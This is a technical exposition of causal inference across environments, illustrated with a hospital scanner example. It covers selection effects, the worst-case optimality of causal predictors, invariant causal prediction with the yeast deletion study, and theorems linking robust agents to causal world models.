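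The modified graph implies the same independences as the true one, provided that the environment variables have no independences among themselves, even given others. This condition holds in a common design with one baseline dataset and several others that each contain a single intervention. The presence of one intervention rules out the others, so they are dependent. The condition fails in a balanced design that tests every combination equally often, because the interventions are then independent. In that case, the researcher can draw the environment nodes without connections or learn the connections from the data. Learning them made little difference to accuracy in the experiments of Mooij and colleagues.

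If the context is endogenous or confounded, the replacement is no longer safe. The independences among the other variables can then depend on whether the laboratory determines the temperature or the two only share a cause, such as location.

### Whether the environment is a random variable

Mooij and colleagues treat the environment E as a random variable, where the probability of each value is its share of the pooled data. If 900 patients come from one hospital and 100 from another, E indicates the first hospital with probability 0.9. This probability reflects how the dataset was assembled and has no medical meaning.

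Some results depend on the share of patients that each hospital supplies. Suppose an analyst pools hospitals with c = 1 and c = 2 and fits a line that predicts severity from the reading, ignoring E. The slope is 0.5 if each hospital supplies half the patients and 0.61 if the first supplies 90% of them. The probability that a patient with a given reading comes from the first hospital also depends on the shares. But whether Y ⊥ E | X_S holds does not depend on them, as long as none is zero, because the condition is that the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every hospital. A test of this condition will still have little power if one hospital supplies very few patients.

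Dawid does not give the environment a distribution. In one of his examples, someone with a headache is deciding whether to take aspirin, and there is no need for a probability that they will take it because they control the decision. Dawid relies on a theory of "extended conditional independence", in which statements such as Y ⊥ F_T | T still make sense and one can, with some care, manipulate them in the usual way. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, describe Dawid's indicator as an index for a family of distributions, which need not belong to the same probability space.

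Huang and colleagues treat their surrogate variable as uniformly distributed, so every environment is equally likely. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2015) presented an earlier version of the method in *Discovery and Visualization of Nonstationary Causal Models*. They make time a random variable in the same way but call this "purely a formal device".

The choice of view therefore hardly matters for invariance, but treating the environment as an index is safer for prediction in a new hospital. The shares in the pooled data are no guide to how common each calibration will be in future, and they assign probability zero to any hospital outside the dataset.

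### What an environment label stands for

The label E is useful because it is associated with things that affect the scanner readings, such as the calibration. The hospital's name itself has no effect on them. If the data included the calibration, E would add no information about the reading once we knew the calibration and the severity.

Huang and colleagues build this into their equations, which (with E for their surrogate variable) have the form

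$$V_i := f_i\big(\mathrm{PA}_i,\ g_i(E),\ \theta_i(E),\ N_i\big).$$

Here θ_i(E) contains the changing parameters of one mechanism, and g_i(E) contains hidden factors that may influence several variables. These quantities are unobserved, but they are functions of E, so conditioning on E holds them fixed. Huang and colleagues draw arrows out of E for practical purposes and do not regard it as a cause in any substantial sense.

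Leaving E out can create false arrows. Suppose one hospital has more heavily exposed patients and also a scanner that reads too high. Given severity, exposure and the reading are independent within each hospital but dependent in the pooled data, because a highly exposed patient probably comes from the hospital with the high readings. A search that ignored E would connect exposure directly to the reading. Under the assumptions of Huang and colleagues, which include faithfulness, a search that can also condition on E finds the correct connections if there are enough data.

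Drawing the environment as a node accounts for hidden factors only if they are constant within each environment, a condition called pseudo causal sufficiency. A hospital-wide treatment policy meets this condition. A patient's income does not, because it varies within a hospital, so if income affects both exposure and severity, comparing patients in the same hospital does not remove its influence.

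It is also easy to attribute a label's effect to the wrong cause. Mooij and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers randomly divided immune cells into batches and added a different chemical to each. The random division makes the batch label unconfounded, but the batches may also have differed in who handled them or at what time of day, so an effect of the batch is not necessarily an effect of the chemical.

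### Selection into environments

Suppose two hospitals use the same scanner, and ambulances take every patient with severity above 0 to hospital B and everyone else to hospital A. The mechanisms are the same for both groups. But among patients with zero exposure, the mean severity is about 0.8 in B and −0.8 in A. The graph has an arrow from severity Y to hospital E, and no set of covariates makes them independent. An analyst who assumed that E was exogenous would draw the arrow the other way and conclude that the disease develops differently in the two hospitals.

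The outcome depends on what determines the choice of hospital:

| What determines the hospital | Connection between E and Y | Invariant sets |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | E ← X1 → Y | {X1} and {X1, X2} |
| Severity | E ← Y | none |
| The scanner reading | E ← X2 ← Y | {X2} and {X1, X2} |
| A hidden cause H of severity | E ← H → Y | none |

Selection by exposure does little harm because it gives the same invariant sets as an arrow from E to exposure. But if doctors scan patients first and refer them according to the reading, the invariant sets are exactly those that were not invariant when the hospitals had different scanners. A researcher who knows only that the hospitals differ in some way connected with the scanner therefore cannot tell whether to use the reading.

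The hidden cause H might be income, if richer patients live near a different hospital and have milder disease. The path through H contains no recorded covariate, so conditioning on exposure or the reading cannot block it. Recording income would solve the problem, because {X1, H} is an invariant set.

In these data, selection by severity, a hidden common cause and a real change in how the disease develops all leave no set of covariates invariant. The explanation may not matter for predictions about future patients of the same two hospitals, since severity given exposure differs between them whatever the cause. But it matters if admissions change. If a health service began to assign patients to hospitals at random, the difference would disappear in the first two cases but remain in the third.

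Selection into the study as a whole also causes problems, and it matters when that selection happens. In *When Selection Meets Intervention*, Dai, Ng and colleagues (2025) imagine a trial of a drug that lowers blood glucose. Glucose and hearing are unrelated in the population, and each is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2 on some scale. Both contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and the trial enrols only people with the disease, whose two values sum to at least 3. The drug then lowers glucose by 0.5 in the treated group.

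The data do not fit the graph E → glucose → enrolment ← hearing, where E records the treatment, although it seems a natural one to draw. Since everyone in the data is enrolled, this graph implies that the distribution of hearing differs between the treated and untreated groups but that the distribution of hearing given glucose does not. In the data, hearing has the same distribution in both groups, because the drug does not affect it, but its distribution given glucose differs. Untreated patients with glucose 1.25 needed a hearing value of at least 1.75 to enrol, while treated patients who now have glucose 1.25 started at 1.75 and only needed a hearing value of at least 1.25. A standard algorithm would return the graph E → glucose ← hearing, which wrongly implies that hearing affects glucose.

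The proposed graph fails because enrolment depended on glucose before treatment, but the graph connects enrolment to glucose after treatment. Dai and colleagues therefore use two nodes for each variable that the treatment affects, one for its value before treatment and one for its value in the data. The same noise enters both nodes, and selection acts only on the values before treatment.

If selection happens after treatment, for instance because patients drop out, the simple graph with an enrolment node is correct. But according to *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025), that graph implies the same changed and unchanged distributions as a real causal effect. If staying in the trial depended on glucose and hearing, hearing would differ between the treated and control groups, but among patients with the same glucose level,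 its distribution would be the same in both groups. A drug that affected hearing by lowering glucose would produce the same result.

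## Why an unchanged mechanism permits prediction in new environments

A causal predictor, which predicts the target Y from its parents alone, can remain valid in an environment that nobody has observed. The argument assumes that no environment alters the mechanism of Y and that no hidden cause links Y to its parents. It has five steps:

1. Every environment produces Y from the same equation, Y := f(PA_Y, N_Y), and the noise N_Y has the same distribution everywhere. In the graph, the environment node E has no arrow into Y.
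2. In every environment the noise is independent of the parents, because no hidden variable affects both.
3. Once the parents have given values, only the noise still varies. The distribution of Y given its parents is therefore the same in all environments, which means that Y ⊥ E | PA_Y.
4. The causal predictor is the mean of this distribution, m(PA_Y) = E[Y | PA_Y]. If it is correct in one environment, it is correct in every other.
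5. If the noise is simply added, so that Y := m(PA_Y) + N_Y, the mean squared error is the variance of N_Y in every environment.

One can also read step 3 off the graph. If a path from E to Y reaches Y through one of its parents, conditioning on that parent blocks the path. Otherwise the path reaches Y through an effect of Y. Since nothing affects E, the arrows at both ends of this path point away from E and Y, so the path must contain a collider. The collider nearest to Y is a descendant of Y. Because the graph has no cycles, neither that collider nor any of its descendants can be a parent of Y, so conditioning on Y's parents leaves the path blocked.

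Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove the result for linear models under a slightly weaker condition, which requires only that the noise in Y be independent of the noises of Y's ancestors. A hidden variable that affects both severity and the scanner reading would therefore not invalidate a prediction from exposure. Environments may also add or remove arrows among the covariates, provided that Y still arises from its parents in the same way.

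A model that predicts from indirect causes alone can fail in a new environment. Suppose that occupation affects exposure, which affects severity, and that workers near one hospital wear protective clothing. Severity given exposure is the same there as elsewhere, but severity given occupation is lower because the clothing reduces exposure. Predictions can also fail when the model leaves out one of several parents.

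*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) also allows the amount of noise in Y to vary between environments, within a finite range. The causal predictor is still the best predictor of Y from its parents, but its error can now differ between environments.

### The errors in the hospital example

Exposure (X1) is the only parent of severity (Y), so the causal predictor is X1 itself. Its error is the variance of N_Y, which is 1 in every hospital.

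In a hospital with scanner calibration c = 1, one can do better by also using the reading (X2). There

$$X_2 - X_1 = N_Y + N_2.$$

The two noises have equal variance, so the best estimate of N_Y is half their sum. Adding this to X1 gives the predictor

$$X_1 + \tfrac12 (X_2 - X_1) = \tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2.$$

It misses severity by (N_Y − N_2)/2, which has variance 0.5. The reading thus halves the error.

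If someone uses the same predictor in a hospital with another calibration, then X2 = c(X1 + N_Y) + N_2 and

$$Y - \tfrac12 X_1 - \tfrac12 X_2 = \tfrac{1-c}{2}\,X_1 + \tfrac{2-c}{2}\,N_Y - \tfrac12 N_2.$$

The three terms on the right are independent, so the mean squared error is

$$\frac{(1-c)^2 + (2-c)^2 + 1}{4} = \frac{c^2 - 3c + 3}{2}.$$

| Calibration of the new hospital | Predictor learned at c = 1 | Causal predictor | Best predictor for that hospital |
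|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| c = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c = 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| c = −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The predictor learned at c = 1 does worse at c = −1 than predicting the average severity for everyone, which has an error of 2. But it has a lower error than the causal predictor for every c between about 0.38 and 2.62, so someone who expects only modest recalibrations would be right to use the reading.

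The average error over new hospitals therefore depends on how much their calibrations vary. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) use a model of the same form, with randomly drawn calibrations, to compare the causal predictor with one fitted to all covariates in the pooled training data. If the calibrations have mean zero, the pooled predictor's average error in new environments is never lower than the causal predictor's. If their mean is not zero, the causal predictor is guaranteed to have the lower average error only if the calibrations vary enough. For instance, if new hospitals have calibrations with mean 1 and variance v, the predictor learned at c = 1 has an average error of (v + 1)/2, which is higher than the causal predictor's only if v is above 1.

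### Why the causal predictor minimises worst-case risk

Let S be an invariant set of covariates, and let m(X_S) be the mean of Y given X_S. Let 𝒫 contain every distribution of the covariates and Y that has the same distribution of Y given X_S as the training data. (All these distributions must have densities with respect to a common measure.) Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also prove that no continuous function of the covariates has a lower worst-case risk over 𝒫 than m.

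To prove this, take any competitor f and any distribution Q in 𝒫. Construct a new distribution P that keeps Q's joint distribution of X_S and Y but draws X_N independently of both. P is also in 𝒫, because Y given X_S has not changed. Under P, the covariates in X_N contain no information about Y, so the best possible prediction is m(X_S). Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - m(X_S))^2\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y - m(X_S))^2\big].$$

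The equality holds because P and Q agree on X_S and Y. So for each distribution in 𝒫, there is another under which the error of f is at least as large as the error of m under the first. The worst-case risk of f is therefore at least that of m.

If S is the set of parents, interventions on the covariates can produce P. To do this, an experimenter would draw the parents from their distribution under Q, draw the other covariates separately, and let the mechanism of Y generate Y from its parents. The causal predictor is therefore optimal if 𝓕, the set of environments to guard against, contains all interventions on the covariates.

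The causal predictor may be optimal for a much smaller 𝓕. In the example, it is enough for 𝓕 to include one hospital with c = 0. Readings there are pure noise, so no predictor can have an error below 1. The causal predictor has an error of exactly 1 at every hospital, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk. If 𝓕 contains only calibrations between 0.5 and 2, a predictor that uses the reading has a lower worst-case risk than the causal predictor.

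The theorem applies to any invariant set, and each set has its own 𝒫. Suppose all hospitals have c = 1 and differ only in their patients' exposure. Then {X1, X2} is invariant too, and the predictor that uses both variables has an error of 0.5 in every hospital. The causal predictor still has an error of 1. It protects against broken scanners, but this 𝓕 does not include any.

*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) examines a case where the proof fails. The mechanisms of some covariates may change arbitrarily, while those of Y and the other covariates stay fixed. Basing the prediction on all the covariates with fixed mechanisms is optimal if the graph meets a certain condition. Otherwise, one generally cannot construct the unfavourable distribution that the proof needs, and a smaller set of covariates may be safer. The paper therefore proposes estimating the largest loss for each candidate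 set.

### Invariance in training and invariance in the next environment

All of this assumes that the invariance extends to the new environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues separate two assumptions:

- Y given X_S has the same distribution in all the training environments. One can test this on the training data.
- It also has that distribution in the environment where the predictor will be used. Without data on Y from that environment, one cannot test this.

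Suppose two training hospitals both have c = 1 and differ in exposure. Both {X1} and {X1, X2} pass the test, and the larger set has half the error, so an analyst has good reason to choose it. This choice is right if the third hospital also has c = 1, but its error is 3.5 if that hospital has c = −1. The data from the first two hospitals would be the same in either case. The causal predictor is safe in both cases, but it too would fail if severity arose differently in the third hospital.

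Arjovsky names two requirements for extending invariance from the training environments to all others. Some relationship must be invariant across all environments, and the training environments must be diverse enough to reveal which relationships are not. Adding hospitals therefore helps only if some of those other relationships differ between them. Splitting one hospital's patients at random adds no diversity, while splitting them by a recorded variable adds some but may destroy the invariance the analyst wants to find, as when ambulances sort patients by severity.

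Arjovsky also shows that the causal predictor is the only invariant one if the environments include every intervention that does not change the target's mechanism. If they include only some of these interventions, other predictors may also be invariant, so an invariant set of variables is not necessarily the set of the target's parents.

### Hidden common causes

Step 2 of the argument fails if a hidden variable H affects both Y and one of its parents. Christiansen and colleagues analyse this case with the model

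$$H := \varepsilon_H, \qquad X := h_2(H, \varepsilon_X), \qquad Y := f(X) + \xi, \qquad \xi = h_1(H, \varepsilon_Y),$$

where ξ has mean zero. The causal function f is the contribution of X to Y, and ξ contains all other influences. Because H affects both X and ξ, the two are usually dependent in the training data.

In the earlier example, X := H + N_X and Y := X + H + N_Y, where H and both noises have variance 1. The causal function is f(X) = X, but a regression on the training data gives 1.5X, because a high X is a sign of a high H. On that data, the regression's mean squared error is 1.5 and the causal function's is 2. If a new environment assigns X at random with the same variance, X no longer predicts H. The error of 1.5X then rises to 2.5, while the causal function's error stays at 2.

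So the distribution of Y given X is not invariant here, but the error of the causal function is. The reason is that Y − f(X) equals ξ whatever an environment does to X. For any other function g, the error under an intervention i is

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(Y - g(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_i\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}[\xi^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\xi\,(f(X) - g(X))\big].$$

The last term can be negative, which is why the regression has a lower error than the causal function on the training data. Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes X independent of H, as the lottery does. Under such an intervention the last term is zero, so no function has an error below E[ξ²]. The causal function has exactly that error under every intervention on X. So if 𝓕 contains at least one confounding-removing intervention, the causal function minimises the worst-case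 risk, whatever the other interventions are.

For linear predictors, it is also sufficient that the interventions can make X vary without limit in every direction. The causal function is then the only one with the lowest worst-case risk. In the example, an environment that adds δ to X adds (1 − b)²δ² to the error of the predictor bX. Unless b = 1, this added error grows without limit as δ grows. If shifts have limited strength and none removes the confounding, another predictor may have a lower worst-case risk.

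All of this requires knowing f, which an ordinary regression does not find. With normally distributed noise, the training data in the example would have the same distribution if there were no hidden variable and Y were 1.5X plus noise of variance 1.5. Data from a second environment can sometimes distinguish the two models. Suppose that environment adds 2 to everyone's X for reasons unrelated to H. If the average of Y rises by 2, the causal slope is 1, and if it rises by 3, the slope is 1.5. Economists use the same reasoning with instrumental variables, which affect Y only through X and are independent of the hidden causes.

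### When the training data do not determine a good predictor

Several causal models can fit the same training distribution but imply different distributions in new environments. Christiansen and colleagues therefore ask when the training distribution is enough to find a function whose worst-case risk is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, whichever of these models is true.

Without limits on the interventions, it may not be enough, even if f is known. In their counterexample,

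$$H := \sigma\varepsilon_H, \qquad X := \gamma A + \varepsilon_X + H/\sigma, \qquad Y := \beta X + \varepsilon_Y + H/\sigma,$$

where A is a recorded variable that affects only X. Since H/σ is just ε_H, the training data contain no information about σ. Now let a new environment set X := iH for some positive number i. There

$$Y = \left(\beta + \frac{1}{i\sigma}\right)X + \varepsilon_Y,$$

so the best slope depends on σ. Any slope other than β can have an arbitrarily large error for some value of σ. The causal slope β avoids this, but it is not the best slope for any particular σ.

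The trouble comes from an intervention that gives the hidden variable a new way of influencing X. Christiansen and colleagues exclude this by considering confounding-preserving interventions, where H enters X only through the same term as in the training data. Adding a constant to X is an example. They prove that the training distribution is sufficient under three conditions:

- Either all the interventions are confounding-preserving, or at least one is confounding-removing.
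- The training distribution determines f on the training support, the region where X took values in training.
- The interventions do not move X outside that region.

Dropping the last condition creates a problem even without a hidden cause. Suppose patients at the training hospitals have exposures from 0 to 10, and patients at a new hospital have exposures up to 20. The disease may develop by the same mechanism there, but the training data don't show what that mechanism does at an exposure of 15. If f could be any continuous function, the data put no limit on its value at that exposure. So for every predictor, some model fits the training distribution perfectly but makes the predictor's excess risk at the new hospital arbitrarily large.

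Prediction outside the support therefore requires an assumption about the shape of f. The assumption is strong enough if it lets the values of f inside the support determine f everywhere. Assuming that f is linear is enough, as is assuming that f is smooth and continues as a straight line beyond the support. Under such an assumption, a predictor can work in environments that are arbitrarily far from the training distribution by the usual measures of distance. But if the effect of exposure levels off at 12, a straight line fitted below 10 will overestimate severity above 12, even though no mechanism has changed.

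A weaker assumption gives an approximate guarantee. Let the slope of f never exceed K, and let no new value of X be further than δ from the support. If 𝓕 includes a confounding-removing intervention, any function that respects the limit on slopes and agrees with f on the support has a worst-case risk within

$$4\delta^2K^2 + 4\delta K\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\xi)}$$

of the lowest possible. If K and Var(ξ) are both 1, the lowest possible risk is 1 and the bound is 0.44 for δ = 0.1 but 8 for δ = 1. It's therefore informative only close to the training data. When every intervention removes the confounding, the second term disappears and the bound at δ = 0.1 falls to 0.04. For confounding-preserving interventions, a similar bound is much looser, at 3.32 for the same distance.

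If the analyst records only the hospital's name as the environment, nothing in the data limits how far the next hospital's covariates may lie from those already seen, and the analyst cannot detect the gap from the new name alone.

### Does good prediction require a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that, conversely, someone who predicts well in many environments must in a certain sense know the causal structure. They consider an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff, or utility. The decision may be a prediction, with utility equal to minus the error. The agent's regret in an environment is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best possible policy there.

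The theorem concerns local interventions, which change the value of a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2 to it. An environment may also apply one of several local interventions at random. If an agent has zero regret in all such environments, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that affects the utility. If its regret is at most some small δ, its decisions determine an approximate model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit some arrows that represent weak effects.

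The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor must decide whether a patient has a disease, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The disease has an unknown probability p. An environment gives each patient the disease with probability q and otherwise leaves the probability at p, so the overall probability of illness becomes q + (1 − q)p. The doctor knows q and scores best on average by answering "ill" when this overall probability exceeds one half. If the doctor switches at q = 0.375, an observer can calculate that p = 0.2. If the doctor's regret may be as high as 0.1, the probability of illness at the switch could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, so the observer can conclude only that p is between 0.12 and 0.28. Repeating the test with another variable set to different values shows whether that variable affects the disease.

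The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent does well under interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it cannot observe.
- It knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that succeeds without being told is covered too.
- Its decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, apart from the decision's own direct contribution. This holds for prediction but not for most problems where an agent acts repeatedly.
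- The best policy is not the same in all environments.
- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes, and the observer knows the utility function.

Even then, the result holds for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its mean.

The causal predictor in the hospital example has the same error for every calibration and contains no information about the scanner, but it is not a counterexample, because its regret is not small. The best predictor for a hospital with calibration c has an error of 1/(1 + c²), so the causal predictor's regret is c²/(1 + c²). This is 0.5 at c = 1 and 0.9 at c = 3. To have a small regret in every hospital, an agent must know how severity affects the reading. Minimising the worst-case risk requires knowing only the mechanism of Y.

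Data on X and Y from one environment generally do not reveal which causes the other. Richens and Everitt conclude that no method using only such data can guarantee a small regret under known interventions on both variables, because its policies would then reveal the causal direction. Covariates from the new environments could help even without values of Y, because an intervention on Y changes the distribution of X only if Y affects X.

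The theorem shows that one can calculate a causal model from the agent's policies. It does not show that the agent stores such a model or reasons with it, or that training will produce an agent as robust as the theorem assumes. Success in a handful of new hospitals is much weaker evidence of robustness than the theorem requires, and Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts need only part of the causal model. The theorem also does not cover some shifts, such as changes in how people are selected into the data.

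### New goals instead of new environments

A sequel, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another. A world model here is an estimate of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal consists of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, one can estimate each P from its behaviour with an error of at most

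$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n = 101 and 0.02 when n = 1001.

The observer again looks for the point at which the agent changes its choice. The agent must take action a in state s a hundred times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: reaching s′ at most k times, or reaching it more than k times. If the probability P that the action leads to s′ is 0.3, a capable agent changes its choice when k is near 30.

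Richens and colleagues prove that the probabilities cannot be inferred from the behaviour of an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes, even if that behaviour is optimal. The theorem on inferring the probabilities does not cover agents that fail completely at some goals, but they recovered fairly accurate models from such agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of subgoals the agents could handle.

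Later work relaxes the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to environments the agent only partly observes. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that agents competent at a narrower range of tasks encode a partial world model.

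These world models contain less causal information than the 2024 theorem requires. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within a single time step. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next are almost always also compatible with Y affecting X. An agent could therefore pursue every goal optimally without knowing whether intervening on X would change Y.

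## Finding invariant predictors from a list of environments

An analyst with data on many patients from each of several labelled hospitals can look for invariant sets without knowing the causal graph. The analyst can check directly from the data whether severity depends on a given set of covariates in the same way in every hospital.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned this comparison into a method, invariant causal prediction, which has three steps:

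1. For every subset S of the covariates, including the empty one, test at significance level α whether the regression of Y on X_S is the same in all environments.
2. Keep each subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return the covariates that belong to all the subsets kept.

For linear models, they propose two tests. The first fits a linear model to all environments but one, uses it to predict Y in the remaining environment, and checks whether the errors are larger than expected by chance. It repeats this for each environment. The second, which is faster, fits a single linear model to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment.

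Suppose two hospitals supply equally many patients and differ only in their scanners, with c = 1 and c = 2. With unlimited data, the faster test compares these residual variances:

| Covariates used | Hospital with c = 1 | Hospital with c = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | accept |
| Exposure | 1 | 1 | accept |
| Reading | 0.75 | 0.25 | reject |
| Exposure and reading | 0.56 | 0.24 | reject |

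The two accepted sets, the empty set and {X1}, share no variables, so the method returns no variables. Now suppose that exposure also has variance 4 instead of 1 in the second hospital. The variance of severity there rises to 5, so the test rejects the empty set. Only {X1} remains, so the method returns exposure.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, everything it returns is a parent of Y:

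$$P(\hat S \subseteq \mathrm{PA}_Y) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the parents of Y form an invariant set, which a valid test rejects with probability at most α. If the test accepts this set, the intersection of all accepted sets must lie inside it. The analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of subsets tested, because the proof requires a correct decision only about the set of parents. The analyst also doesn't need to know which variables the environments act on, as long as they don't act on Y.

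The same tests give confidence intervals for the causal coefficients. Each is the union of the coefficient's intervals from all accepted regressions, and it contains the true value with probability at least 1 − 2α. Peters and colleagues applied this method to data on 4,739 American pupils to find out what affects whether a pupil later earns a university degree. Their two environments were pupils who lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college and pupils who lived further away. The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 subsets of covariates. The intervals excluded zero for only two covariates, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree.

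In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, with 1,000 datasets from each, invariant causal prediction wrongly included a variable in at most about 5% of datasets, as guaranteed. The error rates of all the competing methods reached 40% or more in some systems. Invariant causal prediction was best at finding the exact set of parents in 23 systems, while a method that relies on non-normal noise was best in 54.

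### Why the answer may be empty

An empty answer is common and never violates the guarantee. With a single environment, the empty set trivially passes the invariance test, so the method returns the empty set. With unlimited data, adding environments can only enlarge the returned set, because a new environment can rule out more subsets but cannot make a rejected subset pass.

Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, give a formula for that set. If the distribution is faithful to the graph, all variables are observed and E is exogenous with no arrow into Y, the method returns

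$$\mathrm{PA}_Y \cap \big(\mathrm{CH}_E \cup \mathrm{PA}(\mathrm{AN}_Y \cap \mathrm{CH}_E)\big),$$

where CH_E contains the variables that E points to and AN_Y contains all direct and indirect causes of Y. A parent of Y therefore appears in the answer in two cases: the environment acts on it directly, or it is a parent of some other cause of Y on which the environment acts.

For example, suppose age affects both exposure and severity, and hospitals differ in how exposure arises at a given age. The method finds exposure because the environment acts on it. It also finds age, because conditioning on exposure alone opens the path E → exposure ← age → severity. Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, a single intervention can be enough to find all the parents of Y if it acts on a parent that all the other parents affect directly. Exceptions require coincidences among the coefficients.

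But suppose that occupation affects exposure, exposure affects severity, and hospitals differ only in their patients' occupations. Then {occupation} and {exposure} are both invariant sets, because severity is independent of the hospital given either variable. Invariant causal prediction returns their intersection, which is empty. The empty set is not invariant, since average severity differs between hospitals. So the output of invariant causal prediction is not always a safe basis for prediction, even when it contains no mistakes.

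Mogensen and colleagues propose returning the union of the minimal invariant sets instead. An invariant set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is invariant. In the occupation example, the union is {occupation, exposure}. They prove that the union contains only direct and indirect causes of Y and, under the same conditions as the formula, is itself invariant. However, this method places a stronger requirement on the test. If the test wrongly accepts a set because the sample is small, that set can add variables to the union that do not affect Y, whereas an extra set can only shrink an intersection.

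The answer may also be empty because the model is wrong. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) warns that tests of invariance may fail when some parents of Y are unobserved. For example, if a hidden variable affects both exposure and severity, severity given exposure may differ between hospitals, and the test may reject every subset. A wrong subset might pass instead, but Peters and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the method still returns only direct or indirect causes.

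### The yeast experiment

Peters and colleagues tested whether their method could predict the effects of yeast gene deletions that were not in its training data. They used existing measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as another. An environment may mix many interventions because the distribution of Y given its parents is the same under each of them.

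To keep the test fair, they divided the deletion strains into three groups. When they examined whether gene A affects gene B, they used only the two groups that did not include the deletion of A, and left out any deletion of B. They then checked the prediction against the strain that lacked A, and counted it as confirmed if the activity of B in that strain fell in the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of all pairs meet this standard, so that is the success rate of random guessing.

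Testing every subset of 6,170 genes was impossible, so for each target the researchers preselected ten candidate genes with a standard regression method and tested only subsets of at most three, 176 in all. They set the significance level so that the chance of even one false discovery would be 1% if the model were right. They also discarded targets for which no subset fitted reasonably well.

The method made eight predictions that were testable with the data, and six were confirmed. Random guessing would get more than four right in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. The competing methods had one or two confirmed effects among their top eight predictions.

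The result depended on some of the analysis choices. With a different preselection method, five of eight predictions were correct. When Peters and colleagues relaxed the requirement that some subset fit well, the method made 21 predictions, of which nine were correct. All these rates are far above chance, but the method found very few of the effects in the data. The check also counts indirect effects, so a confirmed gene may not be a parent of the target. Each confirmation also relies on a single measurement.

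Mogensen and colleagues applied their method to the same data and found 23 pairs, of which seven were confirmed. When they required much stronger evidence that the target differed between environments, more than 80% of the pairs were correct, but they found at most five. Both experiments test whether a method finds causes, not how well the resulting regressions predict gene activity in a new environment.

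### What invariance identifies

Invariance alone does not single out the parents. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes the whole family of invariant sets. If no environment changes the mechanism of Y, and two further conditions hold, then

$$\{S : Y \perp E \mid X_S\} = \{S : \mathrm{PA}_Y \subseteq S \text{ and } S \text{ contains no descendant of } Y\}.$$

The conditions are:

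- **Parent activation.** If S omits a parent of Y, the distribution of Y given X_S differs between at least two environments.
- **Descendant activation.** If S includes a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given X_S differs between at least two environments.

One half of the proof uses the graph. Given its parents, Y is independent of its other non-descendants, so adding them to the set leaves the distribution of Y unchanged and the set invariant. The other half follows immediately from the two conditions, which assume that every other set fails. The theorem therefore specifies what the environments must reveal more than it identifies which environments are informative.

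In the hospital example, parent activation fails if the hospitals differ only in their scanners, because the empty set is invariant even though it omits exposure. If they differ only in exposure, descendant activation fails, because {X1, X2} is invariant even though the reading is an effect of severity.

Parent activation alone ensures that every invariant set contains all the parents, so the intersection of these sets is exactly the set of parents, even if some of them also contain descendants. Without parent activation, the intersection may omit some or all of the parents. An analyst who wants only the parents therefore doesn't need descendant activation. An analyst who chooses the largest or most accurate invariant set does need it, because otherwise that set may include a scanner reading that becomes misleading in the next hospital.

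Parent activation can fail even if the distribution of every parent changes. Patel suggests that shifting each parent's distribution given the other parents is enough, provided the effects do not cancel. The occupation example is an exception. The distribution of exposure differs between hospitals, but {occupation} is still invariant because the environment affects exposure only through occupation. Parent activation can also fail if the response levels off, for example if exposure is so high in every hospital that more of it would not change severity.

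Patel checked the theorem on simulated data with eight covariates, three of them parents of Y. With 1,000 observations, the test accepted the full set of parents in all eight simulated systems and rejected every set made up of only some of the parents. It also accepted every set consisting of the parents and one other non-descendant, as the theorem predicts. But in two of the eight systems it wrongly accepted some other set with fewer than three covariates. With 2,000 observations, this happened in one system.

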